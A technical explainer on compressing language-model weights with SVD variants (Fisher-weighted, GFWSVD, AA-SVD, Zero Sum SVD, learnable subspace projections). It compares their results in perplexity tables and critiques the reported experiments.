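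The two-sided formula also suggests why adding Fisher information to activation weighting can hurt performance. *Compressing What Matters* (Ntovas, Doumanoglou and colleagues, 2026) added FWSVD's parameter importances to the activation-weighted SVD of SVD-LLM V2, and BERT-type models performed worse than with activation weighting alone. Replacing the parameter importances with an importance score for each neuron often improved performance. FWSVD's importances already include the energy of the input channels, so multiplying them into C may count that energy twice. Importance scores for output neurons would instead supply a diagonal B, which the activation-weighted SVD lacks.

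### K-FAC: separate averages for inputs and gradients

Optimisation researchers had already worked out how to estimate A and B. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, introduced K-FAC to speed up training, and researchers have since used its curvature estimates to separate kinds of behaviour in trained models. The method starts from vec(gxᵀ) = x ⊗ g, which gives

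F = E[xxᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ] ≈ E[xxᵀ] ⊗ E[ggᵀ].

So A is the matrix C that the activation-weighted SVD already uses, and B is the second-moment matrix of the output gradients. With these factors, the two-sided SVD adds a correction for the loss to the activation-weighted SVD.

The approximation replaces the average of a product with a product of averages. It is exact if inputs and output gradients are statistically independent, and *Scalable and Practical Natural Gradient for Large-Scale Deep Learning* (2020) describes K-FAC as assuming this independence. Martens and Grosse call it "a major approximation" that is unlikely to become exact under realistic conditions. But they found that it captured the coarse structure of the Fisher in a small network trained on images of handwritten digits.

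K-FAC's estimate could be far off for a component that matters on only a few tokens. By the formula for vec(D)ᵀFvec(D), removing σuvᵀ gives a weighted error of σ²E[(vᵀx)²(uᵀg)²] under the full Fisher. Suppose (vᵀx)² is 100 on one token in a hundred and zero otherwise, and (uᵀg)² has the same distribution. Each averages 1, so K-FAC estimates the weighted error as σ². The correct value is 100σ² if both are large on the same tokens and zero if they are never large together.

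In a transformer, attention lets the output at one token affect the loss at later tokens, so the exact curvature includes terms for pairs of tokens. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) derives these terms and concludes that a Kronecker estimate should be more accurate for losses that do not couple tokens.

### GFWSVD: fitting both factors to the Fisher

Without assuming independence, Chekalina and colleagues' GFWSVD (generalised Fisher-weighted SVD) finds the A and B that minimise ‖F − A ⊗ B‖_F, where F is the empirical Fisher. A fixed rearrangement of F's entries turns this into a best rank-one approximation problem, which SVD again solves.

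A simple way to find it is to start with any suitable A and alternate between two averages over the recorded gradients, rescaling after each step:

1. Set B to the average of GAGᵀ.
2. Set A to the average of GᵀBG.

Chekalina and colleagues use the Lanczos method, a faster algorithm that uses the same kinds of products and never forms F. It took 183 seconds for the layer with 45 million weights. For single-token gradients, step 2 gives A = E[(gᵀBg)xxᵀ], which is C with extra weight on the tokens where the loss is most sensitive. GFWSVD can therefore differ from the activation-weighted SVD on the input side as well.

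They compressed Llama 2 7B Chat, a version of Meta's 2023 model tuned for conversation, and compared GFWSVD with four other methods. One of them, Basis Sharing, also exploits similarities between layers by sharing parameters across them. The original model had a perplexity of 6.94 on WikiText-2, and the compressed versions had the following:

| Method | 20% removed | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
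| FWSVD | 66.18 | 2,572 | 9,286 | 36,578 |
| ASVD | 18.33 | 97.68 | 2,992 | 16,896 |
| SVD-LLM | 12.10 | 18.29 | 25.16 | 56.72 |
| Basis Sharing | 11.1 | 15.40 | 17.26 | 35.12 |
| GFWSVD | 11.1 | 13.92 | 16.70 | 37.80 |

At 40 percent compression, GFWSVD's perplexity is 34 percent lower than SVD-LLM's. Its mean accuracy on six reasoning tasks is 41 percent, compared with 38 percent for SVD-LLM and 59 percent for the uncompressed model. With half of the parameters removed, Basis Sharing has a lower perplexity than GFWSVD, and all three methods are within one percentage point of each other in accuracy.

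Some of the baseline figures may be unreliable. ASVD's 2,992 also appears in the paper's results for Llama 3.1 8B at the same compression, so one may be a copying error. A second table for Llama 2 gives ASVD a perplexity of 27.73 at 20 percent, instead of 18.33. The FWSVD baseline may also differ from the original method. Chekalina and colleagues' formula puts its diagonal matrix on the left of W, which is the output side, judging by the order of their compressed factors. If their code follows the formula, it weights output channels, whereas Hsu and colleagues weighted input channels.

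### Do the gradients explain the gain?

The comparison between GFWSVD and SVD-LLM does not isolate the effect of Fisher weighting, because the two methods also distribute ranks differently. Chekalina and colleagues set GFWSVD's ranks using ASVD's per-layer importance scores, but ran SVD-LLM with its default settings, which compress every layer by the same ratio.

Rank allocation probably has its clearest effect at light compression. With 5 percent of the parameters removed, SVD-LLM has a perplexity of 8.80, worse than FWSVD's 7.52 and GFWSVD's 7.16. Removing 5 percent of a square layer's parameters requires cutting its rank to 47.5 percent of its width, so a uniform ratio discards more than half of the components in every such layer, while an uneven allocation can leave the sensitive layers untouched.

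The calibration data may differ too. GFWSVD used 9,600 samples from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, whereas SVD-LLM's original experiments used WikiText-2. If the default settings kept WikiText-2, SVD-LLM had an advantage on that test set, and GFWSVD may have had one on others. The second table fits this pattern. At 20 percent compression, the methods are almost tied on WikiText-2, with perplexities of 11.13 for GFWSVD and 11.23 for SVD-LLM, but on the Penn Treebank GFWSVD scores 50.50 and SVD-LLM 98.91. However, changing the calibration text to C4 lowered SVD-LLM's Penn Treebank perplexity by only about 10 percent on LLaMA-7B, which suggests that calibration does not explain the whole gap.

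Chekalina and colleagues tested how much the correlations in A and B matter. At 15 percent compression, perplexity on WikiText-2 was 22.00 for FWSVD, 11.06 for GFWSVD with only the diagonals of the factors, and 10.06 for GFWSVD with the full factors. Most of the improvement over FWSVD came without the off-diagonal entries. At 10 percent compression, the perplexities were 11.53, 10.94 and 8.77 in the same order, and most of the improvement came from including the off-diagonal entries.

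Keeping only the off-diagonal entries gave perplexities of 10.22 and 8.85, nearly as good as those from the full factors. This variant is hard to interpret because a nonzero symmetric matrix with zeros on its diagonal must have a negative eigenvalue, so it has no Cholesky factor unless we first alter it.

A more direct test of the output side would compare GFWSVD with a version that sets B to the identity, using the same A, ranks and calibration text. Also replacing A with C would show how much the gradients add to activation weighting.

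The paper's BERT results also favour GFWSVD, with an average GLUE score of 0.75 against 0.68 for FWSVD at rank 250. But the scores for two tasks, MRPC and MNLI, are identical at almost every rank for three of the four methods, so the detailed results probably contain errors.

Further training again shrinks the differences. Dobi-SVD trains the low-rank factors after an initial decomposition. Starting it from GFWSVD instead of its usual SVD lowered WikiText-2 perplexity from 10.56 to 10.29 at 40 percent compression and from 7.75 to 7.56 at 20 percent.

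### Is the loss at a minimum?

The two-sided formula drops the first-order term, which is valid only at a minimum of the loss on the calibration data. Llama 2 7B Chat is unlikely to be at such a minimum, because it was tuned for conversation and Chekalina and colleagues computed the gradients on general web text. They acknowledge that trained weights may deviate from the ideal solution, and note that the method would also work with gradients for the true Fisher. Using those gradients would remove the first-order term if the aim were to preserve the model's original predictions.

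The quadratic approximation around the original weights also requires small changes, but the changes here are large. At 40 percent compression, perplexity rises from 6.94 to 16.70, which means the average loss rises from 1.94 to 2.82. The approximation may still rank the components usefully after changes this large, but it no longer guarantees the best result.

A nonzero average gradient causes a further problem through batching. Chekalina and colleagues collected gradients in 75 batches of 128 samples. If M is the average gradient over all data and the samples are independent, the average squared gradient of a batch is

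vec(M)vec(M)ᵀ + (covariance of single-sample gradients)/128.

At a minimum of the loss, M is zero, and batching only divides the empirical Fisher by 128, which does not affect the SVD. Away from a minimum, batching multiplies the relative weight of the first term by 128. If the average gradient accounts for 1 percent of the squared gradient of single samples, it accounts for 56 percent of the squared gradient of batches. A and B would then mostly describe the average gradient over the calibration text, with much less information about individual predictions.

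The estimate is also noisy because it uses only 75 batch gradients. Some of the fitted factors were singular, and Chekalina and colleagues had to enlarge the diagonals of those factors to make them invertible. Like the ridge term for C, this changes the weighting most in the directions where the data provide the least information.

### How much can one Kronecker product capture?

Even an accurate Fisher matrix may not be close to A ⊗ B. The exact matrix is a sum of Kronecker products, and GFWSVD keeps only the largest term. Chekalina and colleagues found that the terms shrink slowly in some layers of Llama 2 7B Chat, so keeping only one may leave out a noticeable part of the curvature.

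Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov (2026), in *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation*, compared Kronecker approximations of the empirical Fisher with the true Hessian, using a two-layer network small enough (about 8,000 parameters) to compute the Hessian exactly. One Kronecker term explained 3.2 percent of the Hessian's squared entries, and 16 terms explained 29.9 percent. Replacing the approximation's diagonal with the exact diagonal of the empirical Fisher raised these figures to 17.8 and 42.3 percent. Some of the remaining error comes from the difference between the empirical Fisher and the Hessian. The percentages do not carry over to a single layer of a language model, because they describe an approximation of the whole network, including the interactions between its layers.

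Adding terms would make the approximation more accurate but would generally remove the closed-form solution. With two terms, the loss change is ½‖L_BᵀDL_A‖_F² plus a second norm with different matrices, and one change of coordinates usually cannot simplify both. Hsu and colleagues gave all the weights in a channel the same importance because of the same obstacle. A single product may still be accurate enough for compression, which only requires identifying the components whose removal increases the loss little.

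No choice of A and B for one layer can represent its interactions with other layers. Yusupov and colleagues compressed pairs of layer types in four language models. When the estimated coupling between the two types was strong, compressing both did more damage than the sum of the damage from compressing each alone.

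## Does preserving a layer's output preserve the network's behaviour?

The activation-weighted SVD keeps a layer's output as accurate as a given rank allows. If the output did not change at all, the network's predictions could not change either. But truncation nearly always leaves some error, and the effect of that error depends on what later layers do with it. Three quantities are easy to confuse here:

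- The activation energy of an input direction d, dᵀCd, measures how much of d the inputs contain.
- The layer error, tr(D C Dᵀ), measures how far the layer's output moves when its weights change by D.
- The network effect is the change in the final prediction. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and compressed models' predictions.

### A layer with one useful output

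For example, a layer could have weights W = diag(1, 5, 2) and three uncorrelated inputs with energies 16, 1 and 0.25. The third input is always 0.5 or −0.5, so the third output y₃ is 1 or −1. The next layer computes the score 4y₃, with zero weight on the other two outputs. The network then answers "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which is about 98 percent when y₃ is 1 and 2 percent when y₃ is −1.

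| Coordinate dropped | Input energy | Layer error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.60 |

If we can keep only one coordinate, input energy favours the first, layer error the second and network effect the third. At rank two, the activation-weighted SVD keeps the first two coordinates and 98 percent of the output energy. The network then answers "yes" with probability 50 percent, whatever the input. (The plain SVD happens to keep the third coordinate at rank two, because the two largest plain singular values are 5 and 2.)

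Fisher weighting would rank these coordinates correctly, because the loss does not depend on the first two outputs. But its small-change approximation predicts a divergence of 0.14 for dropping the third coordinate, less than a quarter of the true value.

In trained models, a criterion that takes account of the layer's output does not always beat one based on input energy. Bini and colleagues compared the two on four language models after removing half of the parameters in the linear layers, without any retraining. The WikiText-2 perplexities were:

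| Model | Original | Ranked by activation energy | Ranked by layer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 27.6 | 534 | 664 |
| OPT-1.3B | 14.6 | 571 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.9 | 125 | 255 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.5 | 36.9 | 22.1 |

The comparison is imperfect because the layer-output version does not reach the lowest possible layer error. It uses perpendicular projections on the input side, which add the extra error described earlier.

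### How errors build up

Compressing one layer changes the inputs of every layer after it. Let X hold a layer's original inputs and X′ the inputs it receives once earlier layers have been compressed. The total error in its output is

WX − W′X′ = (W − W′)X + W′(X − X′).

The activation-weighted SVD minimises the first term. The second is the error from earlier layers, passed on through the compressed weights.

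Sinha and Fleuret (2026), in *AA-SVD*, tracked the total error through the layers of LLaMA-7B with 20 percent of the parameters removed. They measured cosine distance, which is 0 when the compressed and original outputs point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. With plain truncation, the distance was close to 1 from the first layers. With SVD-LLM, it started low but grew with depth and spiked in the deeper layers.

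Errors from different layers also combine in the final prediction. Bini and colleagues measured the KL divergence from truncating each part of Llama-2-7B separately, then all of them together. The joint divergence was 2.1 to 4.3 times the sum of the separate ones. For small changes, KL divergence is quadratic in the size of the change, so the divergences from unrelated errors add up, while two identical errors together cause twice the sum of their separate divergences. The truncation errors must therefore partly reinforce each other, or be too large for the quadratic approximation.

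This also affects how compression methods distribute ranks across layers. Odema, De Micheli and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Calibration and Truncation Error Propagation in Training-Free Low-Rank Compression for LLMs* that estimates of each layer's sensitivity drift as compression proceeds. Estimates made on the uncompressed model can therefore be out of date by the time a method reaches the later layers.

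### AA-SVD: matching the original output from changed inputs

Sinha and Fleuret address this by choosing W′ so that W′X′ is as close as possible to WX. This fits the compressed layer to the inputs it will receive, X′, while keeping the original output, WX, as the target.

This problem also has a closed-form solution. Without a limit on rank, the best linear map from X′ to WX is the least-squares solution

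M = WXX′ᵀ(X′X′ᵀ)⁻¹.

What M leaves unexplained is uncorrelated with X′, so for any W′,

‖WX − W′X′‖_F² = ‖WX − MX′‖_F² + ‖(M − W′)X′‖_F².

W′ appears only in the second term, which is the activation-weighted problem with M in place of W and X′ in place of X. For example, if earlier compression shrinks every input to 80 percent of its size, M is 1.25W and undoes the shrinkage. But M cannot restore information missing from X′. If an earlier layer has dropped y₃ (from the example above) and nothing else is correlated with it, the first term stays large whatever W′ is.

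After compressing the layers of a transformer block, Sinha and Fleuret also refine the block. They train all its low-rank factors together, along with its normalisation scales and biases, so that the block's output matches the original. The table gives WikiText-2 perplexities for LLaMA-7B, which starts at 5.68:

| Quantity minimised in each layer | 20% removed | 20%, refined | 40% removed | 40%, refined |
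|---|---|---|---|---|
| ‖W − W′‖ (plain SVD) | about 20,000 | 7.35 | about 500,000 | 10.93 |
| ‖WX − W′X‖ (activation-weighted) | 7.89 | 6.89 | 13.11 | 8.35 |
| ‖WX′ − W′X′‖ | 8.22 | 7.28 | 14.87 | 8.54 |
| ‖WX − W′X′‖ | 7.68 | 7.08 | 12.19 | 8.52 |

Without refinement, matching W′X′ to WX gives 3 percent lower perplexity than the ordinary activation-weighted objective at the lighter compression and 7 percent lower at the heavier one. Matching W′X′ to WX′ is worse than both, probably because the target is already damaged. With refinement, the ordinary objective performs better, and Sinha and Fleuret use it in their final method. The headline results of *AA-SVD* therefore come from refinement and don't use the objective the method is named after.

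Refinement lowers the perplexity of plain truncation from 20,000 to 7.35, which is better than activation weighting without refinement. This suggests that the layers' ability to compensate for one another's errors matters more than the exact optimum for each layer. It does not show that plain truncation kept the right directions, because refinement can change the directions as well as the strengths.

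Other methods use the same idea. *SAES-SVD* adds a term for accumulated error to each layer's objective and sets that term's weight separately for each layer. *LACE-SVD* (2026) corrects the matrices that write to the residual stream after decomposing them.

### Zero Sum SVD: scoring components by the loss

A different approach keeps the activation-weighted components but uses the loss to decide which ones to drop. Removing component i changes the weights by −σᵢuᵢrᵢᵀ. If G is the gradient of the average calibration loss with respect to W, the loss changes by approximately

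ΔLᵢ = −σᵢuᵢᵀGrᵢ.

This is the score in *Zero Sum SVD*. It can be positive or negative, since removing a component may appear to improve the loss. The method removes each matrix's components in order of increasing σᵢ and uses the scores only to decide which matrix loses a component next. If the predicted loss changes so far add up to more than zero, it picks the negative score closest to zero. Otherwise, it picks the smallest positive score. It stops once it has removed enough parameters.

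The paper tested other rules on LLaMA-7B with 40 percent of the parameters removed. "Free" means that a rule could remove a matrix's components in any order:

| Rule for the next component | Order within a matrix | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest σᵢ in the whole network | By σᵢ | 32,750 |
| Most negative ΔLᵢ | Free | 373,585 |
| Most negative ΔLᵢ | By σᵢ | 369,350 |
| ΔLᵢ closest to zero | Free | 88.7 |
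| ΔLᵢ closest to zero | By σᵢ | 12.0 |
| Zero-sum rule | By σᵢ | 11.4 |

Removing the components with the smallest σᵢ across the whole network makes the model unusable, but SVD-LLM reaches a perplexity of 13.11 with the same kind of components when it compresses every matrix by the same ratio. The same output error evidently does far more harm in some layers than in others, so errors in different matrices are not comparable.

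Within a matrix, however, layer error is a better guide than these loss scores, since respecting the order of σᵢ reduces perplexity from 88.7 to 12.0. This does not prove that layer error is a better guide than the true effect on the network. G is an average over the calibration data, so a component that strongly helps on some tokens and hurts on others can score near zero. The scores are also linear extrapolations, and the failure of the "most negative" rules suggests that these become very misleading when many components are removed at once.

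At 20 percent compression, the method lowers SVD-LLM's perplexity from 7.94 to 6.74 on WikiText-2 and from 15.84 to 10.74 on C4. Since the method keeps the order within each matrix, nearly all of this gain must come from giving the layers different ranks.

Second-order scores tell a similar story. Safari and Hutter (2026), in *SVD-Surgeon*, also start from SVD-LLM's components, and use gradients to estimate how the loss depends on pairs of singular values. They tried two changes. One keeps SVD-LLM's choice of components but adjusts the remaining singular values to make up for the lost ones. The other also chooses the components afresh, by their estimated effect on the loss. With 70 percent of the parameters removed, the WikiText-2 perplexities were:

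| Model | SVD-LLM | Adjusted | Adjusted, with a new choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 944.57 | 47.27 | 46.36 |
| Llama-2-7B | 253.40 | 241.71 | 232.76 |

On OPT-6.7B, nearly all of the improvement comes from the adjustment. The gains on Llama-2-7B are small, perhaps partly because Safari and Hutter applied only a tenth of the calculated adjustment there. To save computation, they also made their new selection only from the components that SVD-LLM would keep and the strongest 30 percent of the rest. Both papers take the directions as given.

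### Learning the subspace from the final output

Bini and colleagues let the final output determine the directions too. Their method, Learnable Subspace Projections (LSP), replaces W with WP, where P = I − UUᵀ and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the removed subspace. For some layers it removes output directions instead, with PW. The method has three stages:

1. Take the initial subspaces from the activation-weighted truncation. The query, key and value matrices of an attention layer all read the same input, so in most models they share one projection.
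2. Choose the ranks by truncating one part of the network at a time and measuring the KL divergence at the final output. Remove the directions that cost the least divergence per parameter saved.
3. Freeze the ranks and all the original weights. Then train every U together by gradient descent, to minimise the KL divergence between the compressed and original models' predictions for the next token.

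The model at the end of stage 2 serves as a control, because it has the same weights, ranks and shared projections as the final one. These are the WikiText-2 perplexities for Llama-2-7B, with calibration and training on 1,024 sequences from WikiText-2's training text:

| Method | 30% removed | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| SVD-LLM, no fine-tuning | 10.4 | 30.2 | 214.9 |
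| LSP before training | 9.4 | 29.8 | 222.8 |
| SVD-LLM with LoRA fine-tuning | 6.5 | 8.4 | 13.3 |
| LSP | 6.6 | 8.0 | 10.9 |

At 70 percent compression, changing only the subspaces lowers perplexity from 222.8 to 10.9, with a standard deviation of 0.12 over three runs. SVD-LLM does about equally badly without the perpendicular projections, so they don't explain the poor starting point. The control therefore shows that subspaces chosen to preserve a layer's output can be far from the best ones for the network's predictions, even at identical ranks.

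This result does not explain why training the projections helps. The initial subspaces may leave out directions that the network needs, as in the example with y₃. Alternatively, each subspace may be nearly right on its own, and training may have adjusted the projections so that their errors cancel. We could test this by putting each learned projection alone into the otherwise intact network and comparing the KL divergence with that of the initial projection. A lower divergence would mean that the learned projection had found more useful directions. If the learned projections did better only in combination, compensation would be the more likely cause.

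Learning a subspace also gives training a lot of freedom, because an r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space has r(d − r) free parameters. At 70 percent compression, a shared query, key and value projection keeps 556 of 4,096 dimensions on average, or about 2 million free parameters in each of 32 blocks. Much of the gain may come from end-to-end training in general, since LoRA fine-tuning reaches 13.3 from a similar starting point by adjusting the weights.

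### How far did the subspaces move?

To see what training changed, Bini and colleagues compared the subspaces with the plain singular vectors of the original weights. The length of such a vector wᵢ after projection, ‖Pwᵢ‖, is 1 if the projection preserves it completely and 0 if the projection removes it. Multiplying the lost length by the plain singular value σᵢ gives the strength removed along that direction.

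Both versions weaken singular values across the whole range, without the sharp cut-off of plain truncation. Compared with the control, the trained version removes more from the strongest quarter and keeps more of the weakest half. This holds in 244 of the 248 compressed parts of Llama-2-7B at 50 and 70 percent compression. Bini and colleagues conclude that activation-weighted truncation discards weak directions that the output depends on, and that training corrects this.

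The pattern is consistent but tiny. In Llama-2-7B, the median difference between the two versions is 1.0 percent of the strength removed. The difference is largest along the top singular vector, but the measure multiplies every change by σᵢ, which gives that vector the most weight.

Training can move a subspace a long way while barely changing this measure. For example, if a layer has two plain input directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), projecting either one onto (1, 1)/√2 leaves a length of 0.71, and so does projecting it onto (1, −1)/√2. The measure is therefore identical for these two subspaces, although they are perpendicular. The angles between the initial and trained subspaces would measure the movement better. Without them, the 1 percent difference could reflect either a slight correction that has a huge effect or a large rotation that this measure misses.

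The effect of the starting point differed between models. Bini and colleagues also tried starting from the directions with the most activation energy. On OPT-125M at 50 percent compression, training reduced perplexity from 534 to 36.6 with the energy start and from 664 to 35.9 with the layer-output start. On Llama-2-7B, the layer-output start still had the advantage after training, with perplexities 20 to 33 percent lower. Preserving the layer's output therefore seems to be a useful starting point for larger models, even though training improves on it greatly.

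In both cases, LSP identifies a subspace rather than individual directions, because rotating the columns of U within the removed subspace leaves P unchanged.

### Does the gain carry over to other data?

The perplexity of 10.9 comes from a model trained and tested on different parts of the same corpus, so some of the gain could come from adapting to WikiText-2 rather than from preserving the network's behaviour. A variant of LSP trained on the ordinary next-token loss shows this effect. At 30 percent compression, it lowered the perplexity of OPT-1.3B to 12.9, below the original model's 14.7. A compressed model with frozen weights can hardly be better at language in general, so it must have adapted to Wikipedia text. The standard version is trained to match the original model's predictions, which should make it specialise less, but it still learns only from the inputs in its training text.

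Training on other text gives a rough idea of how large this effect is. When Bini and colleagues trained LSP on Alpaca instead, Llama-2-7B had a WikiText-2 perplexity of 37.9 at 70 percent compression. In average loss, the logarithm of perplexity, the drop from 222.8 to 37.9 is about 59 percent of the drop from 222.8 to 10.9. This figure is only approximate because the Alpaca run distributed its ranks differently. It may also understate how much of the improvement carries over, because an untrained model calibrated on Alpaca would probably start above 222.8.

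The results on reasoning tasks are similar. With Alpaca as the training text and 70 percent of the parameters removed, LSP averaged 42.2 percent on six multiple-choice tests, against 36.0 for SVD-LLM with LoRA and 32.2 for SVD-LLM without it. Random guessing would score about 32.5 percent, and the original model scores 56.9. Layer-by-layer truncation thus eliminated the original model's margin over guessing, and LSP recovered only about 40 percent of it.

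Bini and colleagues ran the cleanest test, compressing a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 categories. They calibrated the compression on either about 47,000 CIFAR-100 images or an equally large mixture of six image collections. They then measured the compressed model's accuracy on CIFAR-100. To test transfer, they trained linear classifiers on its features for three unrelated datasets. The uncompressed model scores 89.9 percent on CIFAR-100 and 47.4 percent on transfer.

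| Removed | Method | CIFAR-100 accuracy: CIFAR only | CIFAR-100 accuracy: mixture | Transfer: CIFAR only | Transfer: mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | SVD-LLM | 86.2 | 84.1 | 38.1 | 38.6 |
| 50% | LSP | 88.3 | 87.7 | 37.6 | 44.7 |
| 70% | SVD-LLM | 77.1 | 66.2 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| 70% | LSP | 85.9 | 84.6 | 33.0 | 39.6 |

After training on the mixture, LSP beats SVD-LLM by about 6 points on transfer to unrelated datasets at both levels of compression, so its advantage extends beyond the images it trained on. But after training on CIFAR-100 alone, at 50 percent compression, it beats SVD-LLM by 2.1 points on CIFAR-100 and trails it by half a point on transfer, so the subspaces it learned were better only for the predictions it was trained to preserve.

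## Do plain singular vectors already reflect the training data?

The plain SVD uses no data, but the weights it decomposes come from training on data. If training left a record of its inputs in W, the plain singular vectors might already follow the directions that real inputs take, and weighting by C would add less than the formulas suggest. (Here σᵢ, uᵢ and vᵢ belong to W alone again.)

### What gradient descent adds to the weights

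For every token in a batch, gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of gxᵀ, the outer product of the output gradient g and the input x. After training,

W = W₀ − Σₜ ηₜgₜxₜᵀ.

W₀ is the matrix of random initial weights, t runs over every token the layer processed during training, and ηₜ is the step size divided by the number of tokens in the batch.

Let ΔW be the learned change, W − W₀. For a direction d of length one, ΔWd = −Σₜ ηₜ(xₜᵀd)gₜ. If no training input had a component along d, this is zero, and W still treats d exactly as the random initial weights did. For directions that did occur, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

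‖ΔWd‖² ≤ (Σₜ ηₜ²‖gₜ‖²)(Σₜ (xₜᵀd)²).

The first factor is the same for every d. The second is the activation energy along d during training, multiplied by the number of tokens. The limit on how far W can change along d is therefore lower when that energy is lower.

This is only an upper limit, and the actual changes need not follow the same order. Suppose that a layer starts at zero and learns to reproduce the outputs of diag(3, 1), the matrix from the earlier example, whose uncorrelated inputs have energies 0.01 and 4. With half the squared error as the loss, each step of gradient descent closes a fraction ηc of the remaining gap in a weight, where c is the energy of its input. For η = 0.1, the fractions are 0.001 and 0.4:

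| Steps | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

For about the first 400 steps, the plain SVD ranks x₂ first, which is the correct order by output error. After that, it ranks x₁ first. Once the layer has fitted its target, the weights no longer show which input had more energy. Only a direction with no energy would still be identifiable, because its weight would stay at zero.

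### What blurs the record

The SVD applies to W rather than ΔW, so the random initial weights can hide what the layer has learned. Suppose that W₀ is a large square matrix of independent random entries whose largest singular value is 2s, and that training adds an unrelated rank-one matrix of strength θ. By a standard result in random matrix theory, the top singular vectors of the sum reveal the learned directions only if θ > s. The cosine between the top singular vector and the learned direction is then √(1 − s²/θ²), which is 0.87 for θ = 2s and 0.42 for θ = 1.1s. A weaker change cannot be detected in the top singular vectors, even if the inputs have a large component along the learned direction. Decomposing W − W₀ would avoid the problem for models whose initial weights are public.

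Weight decay shrinks all the weights by a small fraction at every step. This gradually erases W₀, which favors plain SVD, but it also erases what the layer learned early in training. With a step size of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, about 5 percent of W₀ remains after 100,000 steps. If training reaches a point where decay and the average gradient balance, then W = −E[gxᵀ]/λ, where λ is the decay coefficient, and the weights consist entirely of outer products with current inputs. In the example above, λ = 0.1 gives final weights of 0.27 and 0.98, which are in the correct order by output error, while λ = 0.01 gives 1.5 and 1.0, which reverses the order.

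Adaptive optimisers break the outer-product structure. Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. If every input is a multiple of (1, 0.01), gradient descent changes W only along that direction. But Adam's first step changes both columns by the same amount, so it also changes W's output for (0.01, −1), which is orthogonal to every input. Momentum alone preserves the structure because it only combines earlier gradients.

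The inputs to W also change during training because the layers below it are learning too. The same sentence produces different activations at step 1,000 and at the end, and the sum for W includes both. Each term in the sum also has a factor g, so tokens that the model already predicts well contribute little. Even a perfect record would therefore describe the inputs over all of training, weighted by the loss, which differs from C for the finished model.

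### Where trained weights stop looking random

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) tested whether a usable record of the training data survives in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. They started from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives the range of singular values for a large matrix of independent random entries. If the longer side has length n and the shorter side m, the range runs from s(1 − √(m/n)) to s(1 + √(m/n)), where s depends on the variance of the entries. For BERT's 3,072 × 768 up-projection, the first matrix of the feed-forward block, this is 0.5s to 1.5s. The lower limit is zero for square matrices, so only non-square ones can have singular values below the random range.

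Staats and colleagues then compared the input directions vₖ with the eigenvectors fⱼ of the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs, which they estimated from Wikipedia text or books. Their overlap measure is the best match,

Oₖ = maxⱼ |vₖ · fⱼ|.

The overlap would typically be about 0.12 for a random direction in 768 dimensions and 0.06 in 4,096. In the up-projection of BERT's block 10, it exceeded 0.5 for singular values above or below the random range and was much lower for those within it.

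The pattern was broadly the same in the other two models. In block 10, the query, key and value matrices had unusually large singular values, and the corresponding directions overlapped strongly with the data. Pythia's feed-forward matrices had outliers among both their largest and smallest singular values, and the directions at both ends overlapped with the data. The attention output matrices, which write each attention layer's result to the residual stream, had singular values within the range expected of a random matrix and showed almost no overlap with the data.

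The timing also fits the gradient argument. Staats and colleagues examined Pythia's published checkpoints from throughout training and found no overlap at the start. After 1,000 updates, the directions with the largest singular values had begun to align with the data in every type of matrix. Alignment among the directions with small singular values appeared much later, and the attention output matrix eventually lost most of its overlap.

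Plain singular vectors therefore reflect the data in parts of the spectrum, but an overlap of 0.5 still means an angle of 60 degrees. The measure also takes the best match among all eigenvectors without recording which eigenvector matched, so even perfect overlap would not solve the ranking problem, as in the diag(3, 1) example.

### Removing parts of the spectrum

To test whether the outliers matter, Staats and colleagues sorted Pythia's singular values into ten equal groups by size and removed one group at a time from all matrices of one type. Removing the largest tenth greatly raised perplexity for every type. In the up- and down-projections, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing a tenth from the middle. Hsu and colleagues found a similar effect in BERT, but Staats and colleagues found it only in matrices with outliers among the smallest singular values.

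Staats and colleagues also tested BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest singular values and then fine-tuning gave about the same accuracy as fine-tuning the intact model, but removing them after fine-tuning reduced accuracy sharply. They conclude that small singular values become important only after fine-tuning. Another explanation is that the model could recover from the removal during fine-tuning in the first case but not in the second. Pythia's small singular values mattered without any fine-tuning, which also counts against their conclusion. Fine-tuning both models again after the removal would help distinguish the two explanations.

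A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that random-looking weights can matter. Staats and colleagues trained two small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of photos in ten categories, and froze the first two layers of one of them at their random initial values. The frozen network reached 46 percent accuracy and the other 53.5 percent. They removed the singular values that made up 80 percent of the total in the first two layers. The fully trained network stayed at about 50 percent, while the frozen one fell to random guessing because its later layers had learned to use random directions that contained no record of the data.

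### Reading singular vectors as tokens

Interpretability researchers test plain singular vectors more directly by examining what they mean. A language model's last matrix, the unembedding, turns the residual stream into a score, or logit, for each token. Multiplying an output direction uᵢ by this matrix shows which tokens the direction would promote. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) credit Millidge and Black with showing in 2022 that these tokens often form recognisable clusters for attention and feed-forward matrices, and that researchers can edit the directions behind them.

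This procedure runs no text through the model, but the unembedding is also a product of training, and a person still has to decide whether the listed tokens belong together. The list describes what a direction would do if it were active, but not how often it is active. Brown studied the singular directions of image classifiers and found that the strongest direction was systematically less interpretable. In VGG-16, a classifier trained on ImageNet, it tended to represent something like fur or hair, which many classes share.

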